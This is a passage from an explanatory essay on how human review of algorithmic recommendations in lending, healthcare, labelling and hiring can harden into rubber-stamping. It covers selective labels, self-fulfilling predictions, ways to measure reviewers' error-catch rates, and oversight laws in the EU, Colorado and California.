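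The slider led lenders to deviate from the recommended credit limits, which seems to have helped. *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) summarizes the results, reporting that larger falls in late payment and bigger sales orders followed. Lenders can reduce late payment simply by refusing credit, but that would tend to shrink orders, so the combination suggests that they were telling customers apart more accurately.

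The scores were only one input to these decisions, so lenders without the slider could presumably depart from them too. The slider made disagreeing a more natural part of the work, roughly the reverse of the rent fund, where the software made agreeing easier. It may also have helped by making lenders think harder about each customer, whether or not they moved it. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu that gives this some support. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically.

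*Rise of the Machines*, by contrast, reports that in a car-lending experiment, automated underwriting produced 10.2 percent higher loan profits and 6.8 percent lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones, which lenders usually refer to a person. The gap was also wider around thresholds where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

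The experiments tested different things. One let people adjust a model's advice, and the other compared a machine with a human process. Who the people were probably mattered too. A supplier setting a trade-credit limit may have dealt with the customer for years and loses its own money if the customer fails to pay, whereas a car-loan underwriter may know only what is in the file. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found support for this in small-business lending. Loan officers added more profit to an AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, and less when their incentives conflicted with the lender's.

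On this evidence, a single cap on overrides is a crude tool, because it restricts the officer who knows that a customer has just won a large contract as much as the one who wants to meet a sales target. Tracking overrides by reason, as the OCC recommended in 1997, would better distinguish the two cases, provided officers give their real reasons.

### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, argued before the EU's Court of Justice that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a person known in the records as OQ. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. The dispute reached an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

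The answer depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The difficult question was whether a score counts as a decision when a separate lender refuses the loan. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody doubted that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit was a serious enough effect.

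The Court held that calculating a score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding, quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It also worried that a gap in the law could leave OQ without an explanation. If only the lender's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The lender would have to explain it but usually wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

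This reasoning depends on what lenders do with the score rather than on who formally makes the decision, but the Court did not measure what lenders do. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's description and set no threshold for drawing strongly on a score, so a bank that approves 10 percent of applicants below its cutoff might or might not meet the test. The finding also concerned only low scores. A lender could refuse nearly everyone with a low score but carefully consider applicants with high ones, and an overall override rate would hide that difference.

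Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it. Exceptions include explicit consent and national laws with suitable safeguards. The Court sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German law on scoring qualified, but seriously doubted that it did.

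In February 2025 the Court ruled on what a person in OQ's position can find out. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used their personal data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the outcome. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

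## How past decisions become evidence for the rule

When a lender refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, and the applicant can't prove it, even if they know exactly why they were refused. This gap in the records produced the last stage of hardening at the rent fund. A recommendation can also bring about the outcome it predicts, and an office can record its staff's agreement with a model as if it were independent human judgement. In each case, the institution's data support the rule partly because the institution has been following it.

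### Outcomes that nobody observes

Let D = 1 if a lender approves an applicant and D = 0 if it declines, and let Y = 1 if the applicant would repay. The lender records the application and the decision for everyone, but it observes Y only when D = 1. The next model learns from those cases alone. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Among applicants with a score s, the share who would repay is

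P(Y = 1 | s) = P(Y = 1 | s, D = 1) × P(D = 1 | s) + P(Y = 1 | s, D = 0) × P(D = 0 | s)

The lender can calculate every term except P(Y = 1 | s, D = 0), the repayment rate among the people it declined. Statisticians call this term "not identified" because any value from 0 to 1 fits the records. Suppose 100 people score 55, the clerk approves 10 through overrides, and 8 of those repay. The share of all 100 who would have repaid could be anything from 8 to 98 percent. If the clerk had approved none of them, it could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

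A lender can narrow the range by assuming that approved and declined applicants with the same recorded details would repay at the same rate. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, explain that this assumption fails when staff override the score for reasons that aren't in the data. If the clerk chose those 10 tenants because they had new jobs, their repayments are weak evidence about the other 90 and can mislead the lender, even if approving the 10 was a good decision.

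Lenders also use reject inference: they estimate how declined applicants would have behaved and add those estimates to the training data. Kozodoi and colleagues tested several methods on Spanish microloans from the lender Monedo, which had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66 percent went bad, compared with 39 percent of the loans Monedo had approved in the normal way. Most loans to the applicants it normally declined would therefore have gone bad, so their missing outcomes are not evidence that Monedo's cutoff was too strict.

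The random loans also let the researchers check whether reject inference worked. When they trained a model only on accepted loans, about 23.9 percent of the applicants it ranked as safest defaulted. Labelling declined applicants with the old model's predictions raised that share slightly to 24.6 percent, and assuming that all of them would default raised it to 31.4 percent. The researchers' own method reduced the share to 22.1 percent, and they describe the potential of reject inference as modest.

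In a simulation, Kozodoi and colleagues repeatedly used a model to approve loan applicants and retrained it on the results. A lender that tested the model on past accepted loans would have expected about 1.4 percent of new loans to go bad, when the true figure was about 21 percent. The model improved as it gained data, but it remained worse than one trained on all applicants' outcomes.

In theory, retraining can go much further wrong. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with an example, applied here to loans. Nine-tenths of applicants belong to one group and the rest to another, and everyone would repay. The model has a single setting, which raises the small group's score by as much as it lowers the large group's. At zero, the lender approves everyone, and training on everyone's outcomes would keep the setting there. If the setting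 starts even slightly above zero, the lender approves only the small group and sees every loan repaid, so retraining pushes the setting to its maximum. The lender keeps refusing the large group and never sees that they would have repaid. Real models are more flexible than this one, so this is a worst case.

Disagreement between decision-makers can supply some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one official may approve a person whom another would have declined. Kentucky's bail judges differed so much that many defendants detained by one judge would have been released by another. If everyone in an office follows the same recommendation, there is no such variation to learn from. Similarly, a borrower declined by one lender might get a loan from another and prove reliable, but this became less likely once so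 many lenders had adopted the 620 cutoff.

### Predictions that cause their own outcomes

An institution that records everyone's outcomes can still be misled if its decisions changed those outcomes. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 seriously ill patients. With full treatment, 60 of them would die, and the model correctly predicts a 60 percent risk because its training data came from patients who had full treatment. Doctors take the flag to mean that treatment is futile and limit care, and as a result 90 die.

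The hospital records each patient's condition and death, but not that the flag led doctors to limit care. The retrained model learns that 90 percent of such patients die. If doctors treat the next 100 the same way, 90 die again, and the model looks well calibrated, meaning its predicted risks match the actual death rates, even though limiting care caused 30 of those deaths. The higher predicted risk also makes full treatment look even less worthwhile.

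The model also appears to get better at telling patients who die from those who survive. Suppose that another 100 patients, whom the model did not flag, have 20 deaths among them both before and after the change. The AUC, a common measure, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than one who survived, with ties counting as half. The 30 extra deaths raise the flag's AUC from 0.71 to 0.85.

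van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a more general version of this result. In their simplest case, doctors used to treat everyone and now withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome. If the treatment helps both kinds of patient, the model's AUC stays the same or rises, while the patients who lose treatment do worse. They give the hypothetical example of a clinic that reserves radiotherapy for end-stage cancer patients with the best predicted survival. Those patients tend to have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The clinic therefore withholds it from the patients who would benefit most, and the model's predictions look better than before.

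The researchers also prove that if the same model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it can't have changed treatment in a way that affected outcomes. Poor calibration after deployment is therefore a useful warning. In the hospital example, 90 deaths among patients with a predicted risk of 60 percent should prompt someone to ask what changed. Retraining the model removes the discrepancy without explaining it. The proofs cover a simple setting with two kinds of patient and one deployment. In simulations, the problem appeared with ordinary treatment effects, but the researchers did not test it on patient data.

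*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how retraining could lock in a written threshold. In the paper's illustration, a hospital offers a machine that oxygenates the blood only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. A model predicts 9 percent for people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get the machine, and they die. Retrained on these deaths, the model predicts 0 percent. If the machine later improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital won't find out from its own records.

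NaviHealth's length-of-stay projections could produce a similar loop. If insurers stop paying on the projected date, some patients will leave that day because they can't afford to stay. Adding those stays to the database would make the projection look right for the next patient.

A good prediction can also appear wrong because people acted on it. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. If doctors respond in time, the patient's blood pressure never falls, and the warning looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on such cases could learn that these patients are safe and stop flagging them. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* notes that this distortion grows as a tool gets better at preventing the outcome it predicts.

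### Performative prediction

Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions both influence the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and evaluates a model by its average error on the data that result from using it. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on those data produces the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error on the data that would result from using that other model.

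One of their examples is a bank that charges apparently risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. To add some invented numbers, suppose 12 percent of a group would default at the bank's ordinary rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the actual default rate by 0.4 points. If the bank keeps retraining its model, then

next prediction = 12 + 0.4 × current prediction

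The prediction starts at 12 percent, rises to 16.8 and then 18.7, and eventually settles at 20. The model is now stable and accurate, since 20 percent of the group do default. But the bank can't tell from its latest loans that the higher interest accounts for 8 of those 20 points. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles like this if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise it may never settle. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the guarantee also fails if the institution sees outcomes only for the people it accepts.

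A stable model can still be a poor policy. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) points out that stable models can have far higher error than others the institution could have used. Even a performatively optimal model is optimal only for prediction. For the hospital's flagged patients, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) falls from 0.24 under full treatment to 0.09 after retraining, because outcomes are easier to predict when nearly everyone dies. A hospital that chose between the two by this measure alone would pick the retrained model, which led to 30 more deaths.

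### Copied labels

Some models learn from human judgements instead of later outcomes. For example, a model that sorts complaints by topic might learn from topics that staff assigned. If staff see a model's suggestion before they assign a topic, the topics they record reflect both their own judgement and the model's, but the next model learns from those topics as though they were purely human judgements.

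Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. Reviewers accept all the correct ones and catch 20 of the errors. The office compares the model's recommendations with the reviewers' final answers and concludes that the model is 98 percent accurate, when the true figure is 90 percent. A successor that learns those answers perfectly repeats the other 80 errors. If reviewers are less careful the next time and catch only four of them, measured accuracy rises to 99.6 percent. True accuracy also rises, to 92 percent, because of the first 20 corrections. But 76 errors have now passed human review twice, and nobody has gathered any new evidence about them.

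Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured one step of this loop with 410 online workers. In the main experiment, five workers labelled each of 200 quotations from community discussions about COVID-19 and vaccines. When the workers could not see the labels that OpenAI's GPT-4 had suggested, a majority of the five chose 40 percent of those labels. When they could see the suggestions, a majority chose between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the screen presented them.

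This made GPT-4 appear to perform much better. Its average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing labels, was 0.47 against the unassisted answers and 0.79 against the assisted ones, even though GPT-4's labels were the same. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the discussions. The majority labelled four quotations as about "basing decisions on data" when they worked alone, but 19 when they saw suggestions.

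The workers did not seem to be rushing, since they took no less time with suggestions and did about as well on questions that tested basic understanding. Many of the labels were also matters of interpretation, so some of the suggestions may have been improvements, though the higher score can't show that. A second model may not provide an independent check either, because labels from Meta's Llama matched GPT-4's more closely than they matched the unassisted workers'.

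Assistance doesn't always pull people's answers towards the model this strongly. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) found that people who labelled videos with AI help agreed with one another somewhat more than people without it, but matched the group consensus about equally well. The consensus included the assisted answers, though, so the comparison could have missed a shift in the consensus itself. Copying also varies between reviewers. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with a more favourable view of AI corrected fewer of its errors, and bonuses for the best performers made little difference.

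Using reviewers' agreement to fill in missing outcomes could combine copied labels with the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) suggests treating experts' decisions as a guide to the unseen outcome when experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if they decided separately. If they agree because they all followed the same model, the method would treat that model's recommendations as expert opinion and use them to fill in the missing outcomes.

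### How strong are the loops in practice?

Most of the evidence comes from proofs, simulations and experiments that cover a single step. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) called for studies of real systems that record the recommendations, people's responses and the retraining in every cycle of the loop. Such studies still seem rare, so while these loops plausibly harden recommendations in working institutions, it is much less certain how often or how quickly they do.

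The loops should be weak where people often ignore the recommendation. When doctors override nine in ten drug-allergy alerts, the software has little effect on what happens to patients. Virginia's judges sent many defendants to prison despite a recommendation for diversion, and diverted others without one, so the state could observe the outcomes of both prison and diversion for defendants with similar scores. But the judges' choices weren't random, and had the same problem as the clerk's overrides. At ICE, by contrast, the 2017 edit that halved releases also roughly halved the number of people whose behaviour after release could have shown that detention was unnecessary.

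Recording outcomes independently of the decision also helps. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) notes that decisions don't feed back into a model's training data if new cases enter the data whatever the decision was. In the hospital example, a complete register of deaths would prevent the selective labels problem, and the model would have no reviewers' labels to copy. It would not prevent the self-fulfilling prediction, because the register would accurately record 90 deaths.

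People can interrupt both processes by deciding some randomly chosen cases without regard to the recommendation. This can be expensive. About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 random loans went bad, compared with about 770 it could have expected from the same number of ordinary loans. In medicine, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* raises an ethical objection to withholding a model's output from randomly chosen patients. Once doctors rely on the tool as part of standard care, those patients may be at greater risk without it.

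## What monitoring would detect the drift

The override rate is weak evidence of whether reviewers are catching errors. An institution that wants to know whether its reviewers still make the decisions will usually start with it anyway, because its software already records it. Banks have capped and reported overrides for decades, and ICE edited its software partly to bring the rate down.

### Why the override rate fails

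Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases a quarter. Each case has only two possible outcomes, so overriding a right recommendation always produces a wrong decision. The table shows three possible quarters for this office.

| | Model's errors | Errors overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate | Error-catch rate | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers | 500 | 400 | 95 | 4.95% | 80% | 195 |
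| Careless reviewers | 500 | 50 | 445 | 4.95% | 10% | 895 |
| Careful reviewers, better model | 100 | 80 | 99 | 1.79% | 80% | 119 |

The careful and careless reviewers have identical override rates, but the careless ones make more than four times as many wrong decisions. They even do worse than the model alone, which made 500 errors.

In the third row, the vendor has improved the model. Reviewers still catch 80 percent of its errors and override 1 percent of its correct recommendations, but the override rate has dropped by almost two-thirds, to 1.79 percent. A manager watching that rate for rubber-stamping would raise a false alarm. With the old model, the same rate could have meant that reviewers caught only 29 percent of errors, if they overrode 145 of the 500 errors and 34 correct recommendations.

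In general,

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the error-catch rate and *f* is the share of right recommendations that people override. One observed number can't pin down three unknown ones. To learn anything about *c*, the office has to find out which recommendations were wrong.

### Seeded cases

The quickest way for an office to know that a recommendation is wrong is to plant the wrong recommendation itself. The office takes a closed file with a known answer, attaches a wrong recommendation and puts it in a reviewer's queue with the day's other work. The software has to intercept the reviewer's decision before it affects anyone. Anthropic's planted commands in Claude Code were a test of this kind.

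The office needs enough seeded cases to tell a real decline from bad luck. To compare two periods with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, it needs about

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

cases in each period, where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. For a fall from 80 to 60 percent, that comes to about 82. A fall from 80 to 70 percent takes about 294, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

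Without seeding, the office would have to re-examine ordinary cases until it had found 82 wrong recommendations. That would take about 1,640 cases if 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, and about 8,200 if 1 percent are. Seeding therefore saves the most work when the model is rarely wrong, which is also when reviewers have the most reason to stop checking.

Seeding errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. If the model makes 500 errors a quarter, 82 more are a modest addition, but if it makes only 100, they nearly double the number that reviewers encounter. The reviewer in the earlier worked example kept checking for another 100 files after finding each error. Seeded errors would have the same effect, which is good for the people whose cases are under review. But the catch rate would then be measured while the office is seeding errors, and it could drop if the office stopped.

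A more serious weakness is that the person who plants the errors chooses what kind they are. Refusing an obviously eligible applicant tests whether reviewers are paying attention, but not whether they would notice an out-of-date income figure. Staff may also learn to recognise the planted files, or warn each other when a batch arrives. A reviewer who overrode every recommendation would score 100 percent, so the office also has to check how many correct recommendations its reviewers override.

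### Recording the decision before the advice

Like Penda Health's clinics, an office can record what reviewers think before they see the recommendation. Once it learns the right answers, it can tell whether the recommendation improved their decisions.

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues set out a set of related measures for records like these. They argue that agreement with a system is a poor guide to its effect, and define influence as a system's capacity to change a user's mind through its output. This includes making users more or less confident in a decision they don't change.

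A hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 100 of which the model gets wrong, shows how the measures work. Reviewers first answer 70 of those 100 correctly, but keep the right answer in only 40 after seeing the model's recommendation. In the remaining 900 cases, reviewers are right at first in 780, and the recommendation leads them to correct 90 of the other 120.

Reviewers ended up agreeing with the model in 930 of 1,000 cases, or 93 percent. They switched to the model's answer in only 120 cases, or 12 percent, because they had already agreed with it in the other 810. In 120 cases, the reviewers were initially wrong and the model was right. They accepted the correction in 75 percent of these, a rate researchers call relative AI reliance. In 70 cases, the reviewers were initially right and the model was wrong. They kept their answer in 57 percent of these, a rate called relative self-reliance.

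The recommendations raised these reviewers' accuracy from 85 to 91 percent. But their answers avoided 70 percent of the model's errors before they saw its advice and only 40 percent after. An office that tracked only accuracy would miss this decline. If relative self-reliance then fell from 57 percent towards zero over the next year while the other figures held steady, the reviewers would be losing their ability to resist bad advice.

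Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed as much as 81 percent of the time, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied widely. It was highest for X-rays, with an index of 0.27. In the MRI study, the main problem was self-anchoring, the opposite of automation bias: readers tended to keep wrong first answers that the AI could have corrected. One ratio for this divides the odds of keeping a wrong answer against right advice by the odds of accepting a right correction. It would be about 0.3 in the invented office, while Campagner and colleagues report a self-anchoring figure of 6.94 for the MRI readers. A hospital that assumed its readers were too deferential and trained them to be more sceptical could have made this worse.

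Recording a first answer takes time, and reviewers who know that advice is coming may put little thought into their own answer. In the heart-sound trial, participants who had to commit first caught fewer of the AI's errors than those who did not. It therefore seems better to collect first answers on a sample of cases, as a measurement, than to require them on every case as a safeguard.

The records can also mislead once reviewers have learned to answer as the model would. Their first answers will match the model's, so they will rarely switch, which looks like independence. To distinguish this habit from independent judgment, the office has to check whether reviewers' first answers are right in the cases where the model is wrong.

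### Withholding the advice

Reviewers can't defer to a recommendation they never see, so an office can measure deference by hiding the recommendation in randomly chosen cases while the software records what it would have shown. If reviewers agree with 95 percent of the recommendations they see and 82 percent of those hidden from them, seeing the recommendation raises agreement by 13 percentage points.

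It is harder to measure how that effect changes over months of use, and few trials have tried. Wang and Baiocchi propose definitions and a design for doing so. Suppose a hospital compares four groups of doctors in the sixth month of a trial. Doctors who have never had the tool get 80 percent of diagnoses right. The figure is 88 percent for those who get it for the first time that month, 84 percent for those who have had it all along, and 77 percent for those who had it for five months and have just lost it.

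The immediate effect is +8 points, the difference between first-time users and doctors who have never had the tool. The habituation effect is −4 points, the difference between long-term and first-time users. The two add up to the global effect of +4 points, which is what most trials try to measure. The skilling effect is −3 points, the difference between doctors who have lost the tool and those who never had it, which suggests the doctors who lost the tool have also lost some skill.

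A hospital that knew only the global effect would see that the tool was useful but miss that half of its benefit had worn off. It could also misread the trend. If the tool had added 5 points in the first month, the hospital would see only a one-point decline. It would miss that the immediate effect had risen by three points, perhaps because the cases became harder, and that habituation had taken away four.

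Wang and Baiocchi point out that a negative habituation effect can mean that doctors have started either accepting everything the tool recommends or ignoring it. They recommend interviews to find out which. The error-catch rate would also help, since it falls if doctors accept everything but not if they ignore the tool.

Wang and Baiocchi use what they call a stepped double wedge design to estimate all four effects. It randomly assigns people to have the tool throughout, never have it, gain it at staggered times, or lose it at staggered times. A trial with *T* periods has 2*T* groups, so a year of monthly periods would take at least 24 people, and far more for a precise answer.

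Most institutions would find it easier to decide at random, case by case, whether to show the recommendation, but this gives a biased estimate if reviewers adapt to the tool. In the automation-bias example from the first section, a reviewer's agreement with the model rose from 80 percent unaided to 95 percent after long exposure. If the office hides half of the recommendations, the reviewer gets only half the exposure, and agreement on the cases with advice settles near 90 percent. The trial would show that reviewers with advice catch 10 percent of the model's errors, when they would catch 5 percent with the tool always on. It would also understate the tool's effect on accuracy, at 8 points instead of 12.

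For that kind of drift, Wang and Baiocchi's formula puts the long-run bias in the accuracy effect at

−(1 − *s*) × (2*m* − 1) × *b*

where *s* is the share of cases in which people see the advice, *m* is the share of recommendations that are right, and *b* is the strength of the drift. With *s* at 0.5, *m* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.10, the bias is −4 points. But an office that hid only 2 percent of recommendations would have a bias of less than 0.2 points, because its reviewers would have nearly full exposure. Occasional withholding therefore works reasonably well for routine monitoring, at least if people behave as the formula assumes.

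Withholding the recommendation in 2 percent of cases does not measure skill loss, because everyone in the office has used the tool and there is nobody to compare them with. Reviewers also know when the recommendation is missing and may concentrate harder on those files. A clinic would still face the ethical objection from the previous section, although far fewer patients would be exposed than if it withheld advice in half of cases.

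The double wedge's own drawback is that it needs many decision-makers. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of automation bias, it needed more than about 175 to estimate the average global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation if the drift was strong (*b* = 0.2), 833 if it was moderate (0.1), and 3,678 if it was weak (0.05). A hospital network or a national agency could enrol the first number. The design also assumes that nobody updates the model during the trial and that colleagues don't influence one another. If colleagues do, the trial has to randomise whole offices instead of individuals.

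### Signs in the ordinary records

An office that can't run experiments can still learn something from its existing records, though none of them directly shows whether reviewers catch errors.

If the model has a score cutoff, the office can track the size of the jump in decisions at that score. A growing jump suggests that the recommendation is gaining influence, and a shrinking one, like the jump in Virginia's sentences, suggests that it is losing influence. A change of cutoff is especially informative, because if the jump immediately moves to the new score, the decisions are following the setting.

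This takes an analyst a few days a year, but it requires many cases. Even with 400 cases on each side of the cutoff each year, chance alone could easily move the measured jump by 10 percentage points from one year to the next. The comparison also fails if reviewers can adjust the data behind the score, as Poland's job-centre clerks could.

Shrinking differences between reviewers are another clue. If one used to refuse 20 percent of applicants and another 40 percent, and both now refuse 30, they may have stopped using their own judgement. The office first has to subtract the variance that chance would produce. Suppose twelve reviewers each decide 800 randomly assigned cases and refuse about 30 percent. Even if they all judged identically, their refusal rates would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If the observed standard deviation falls from 5 points to 2, the real one has fallen from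 about 4.7 points to 1.2. But good training or the departure of the harshest reviewer also makes reviewers more alike, and offices often buy the model to improve consistency, so convergence is mainly a reason to look further.

Review time is useful mainly at the extremes. Nobody can read a medical file in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each denial. But a longer review isn't necessarily a careful one. A reviewer may take four minutes because the file is open while they answer the phone, and the online workers who copied GPT-4's labels took no less time than those who worked alone. It is more useful to compare the time reviewers spend on right and wrong recommendations, because someone who notices a problem will usually slow down. If reviewers spend no longer on seeded errors than on other recommendations, they probably aren't noticing them. Once managers set a minimum time,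 however, staff will leave files open for longer.

Whatever the office measures, it has to decide when a change is large enough to act on. Factories have long used control charts for this. These plot a measure over time with limits on either side of its normal level, usually three standard deviations away. For an error-catch rate that is normally 80 percent, with 82 seeded cases a quarter, the lower limit is about 67 percent. If the true rate drops to 60 percent, the first quarter's result will fall below that limit nearly nine times in ten. If it drops to 70 percent, that will happen only about one time in four, so to detect small declines the office needs a chart that adds up shortfalls over several quarters.

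Control charts can hide hardening. Many analysts recalculate the limits from recent data, so if the catch rate falls by two points a quarter, the limits fall with it. The office should set the limits from an early period for which it has good evidence that people were checking, and then leave them unchanged. The chart also has to track the right measure. In the opening example, a chart of the override rate would have limits of roughly 4.3 and 5.6 percent. It would trigger an alarm when the model improved but not if the careful reviewers became careless.

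The easiest record to keep is a dated log of every change to the model, its thresholds and its defaults. Without one, analysts can't tell whether reviewers changed or the software did, a problem throughout ICE's version history. The log should also cover staff targets, caseloads and training guides, because these can turn advice into a rule without any change to the code. Vendors sometimes change a product without telling the customer. To catch this, the office can run the same few hundred old files through the system each month. If the recommendations differ and the log is blank, someone has made a change without recording it. The log is more useful if someone with the power to reverse changes reads it.

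### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal duties on human oversight. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also monitor how the system works and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

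These duties were scheduled to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Neither article sets a rate at which reviewers must catch errors or requires anyone to measure it. An organisation could comply on paper by appointing well-trained reviewers with full authority to disagree, even if they approved everything. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. The rent fund's default took about three years to harden, and if the fund had deleted its records after six months, nobody could have shown that its clerk used to disagree with one suggestion in eight.

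Colorado puts more of the burden of proof on the institution. Its law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers fields such as employment, lending, housing and insurance. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the law applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The state's Attorney General adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that address when a tool meets this test.

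*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text of Rule 6.2, under which an employer's tool is "presumed to Materially Influence" a hiring decision if it produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision. The next rule gives the example of a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut the presumption.

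An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information besides the AI's output, and had enough time, expertise and authority to do so. These requirements are sensible, and naviHealth's overloaded case managers would have struggled to meet some of them. But they only cover the conditions for a good review, so meeting them doesn't show that the review catches errors.

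The list of evidence also includes decisions that were "not consistent with" the tool's output. Letting employers cite these could backfire because it rewards overrides whether or not they are right. In the opening example, the careless reviewers could produce 495 such decisions a quarter, as many as the careful ones. An employer who knew the rule might encourage a few pointless overrides for the record.

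The presumption only settles whether the law covers a tool, not whether the employer discriminated. If the law does cover it, a rejected candidate must get an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days and can ask for a human to review the decision. The employer has 45 days to finish the review, and AI "may not assist" in it, which makes the review a kind of small withholding design. If employers recorded how often the reviewers reached a different answer, they would learn something about the first round of decisions, though only for candidates who asked for a review.

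An employer can also avoid the law by changing what the tool displays. Colorado's statute excludes software that only summarises or organises information for a person to review, without an influential score, ranking, recommendation or similar inference. Removing the recommendation might reduce deference, because the reviewer would have nothing to accept. But a summary that leaves out a candidate's best job could influence the decision just as much, and that influence would be harder to detect.

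California's rules also take effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Zweifel-Keegan, they apply only if a business uses a tool's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement means that the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A company whose reviewer meets this test is therefore exempt, whereas in Colorado it is covered by default and has to argue that it shouldn't be. Colorado's approach seems better suited to the problem of hardening, since it doesn't treat a reviewer's presence as proof of a review.

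Businesses have objected to the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, urged the state to narrow the presumption in the October draft to match the statute. Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months to comply and complained that the state had not estimated the cost. The state had answered earlier requests for more time by saying it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw noted that this promise would not bind it later.

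It may be some time before anyone learns how the rules work in practice. Staney reported on 3 December that they were adopted but not yet final. In a challenge by the AI company xAI, a court has also paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation.

### Can oversight duties make things worse?

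A duty to keep a human in charge may fail and also mislead the governments that rely on it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world and argued that they give governments a false sense of security. Twenty of the 41 took the least demanding approach, restricting only decisions made "solely" by automated means. An agency can avoid that restriction by adding a person.

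Green notes that most research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting a bad prediction. Green argues that because the policies still treat oversight as a safeguard, an agency can use it to justify a tool that it would otherwise have had to defend or abandon. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the clerk who signed. Green was writing about governments, but Cigna's doctors fit this description well.

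Green would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency could not use the tool until the public had reviewed and approved that justification. Green does not want the algorithm to decide without a human.

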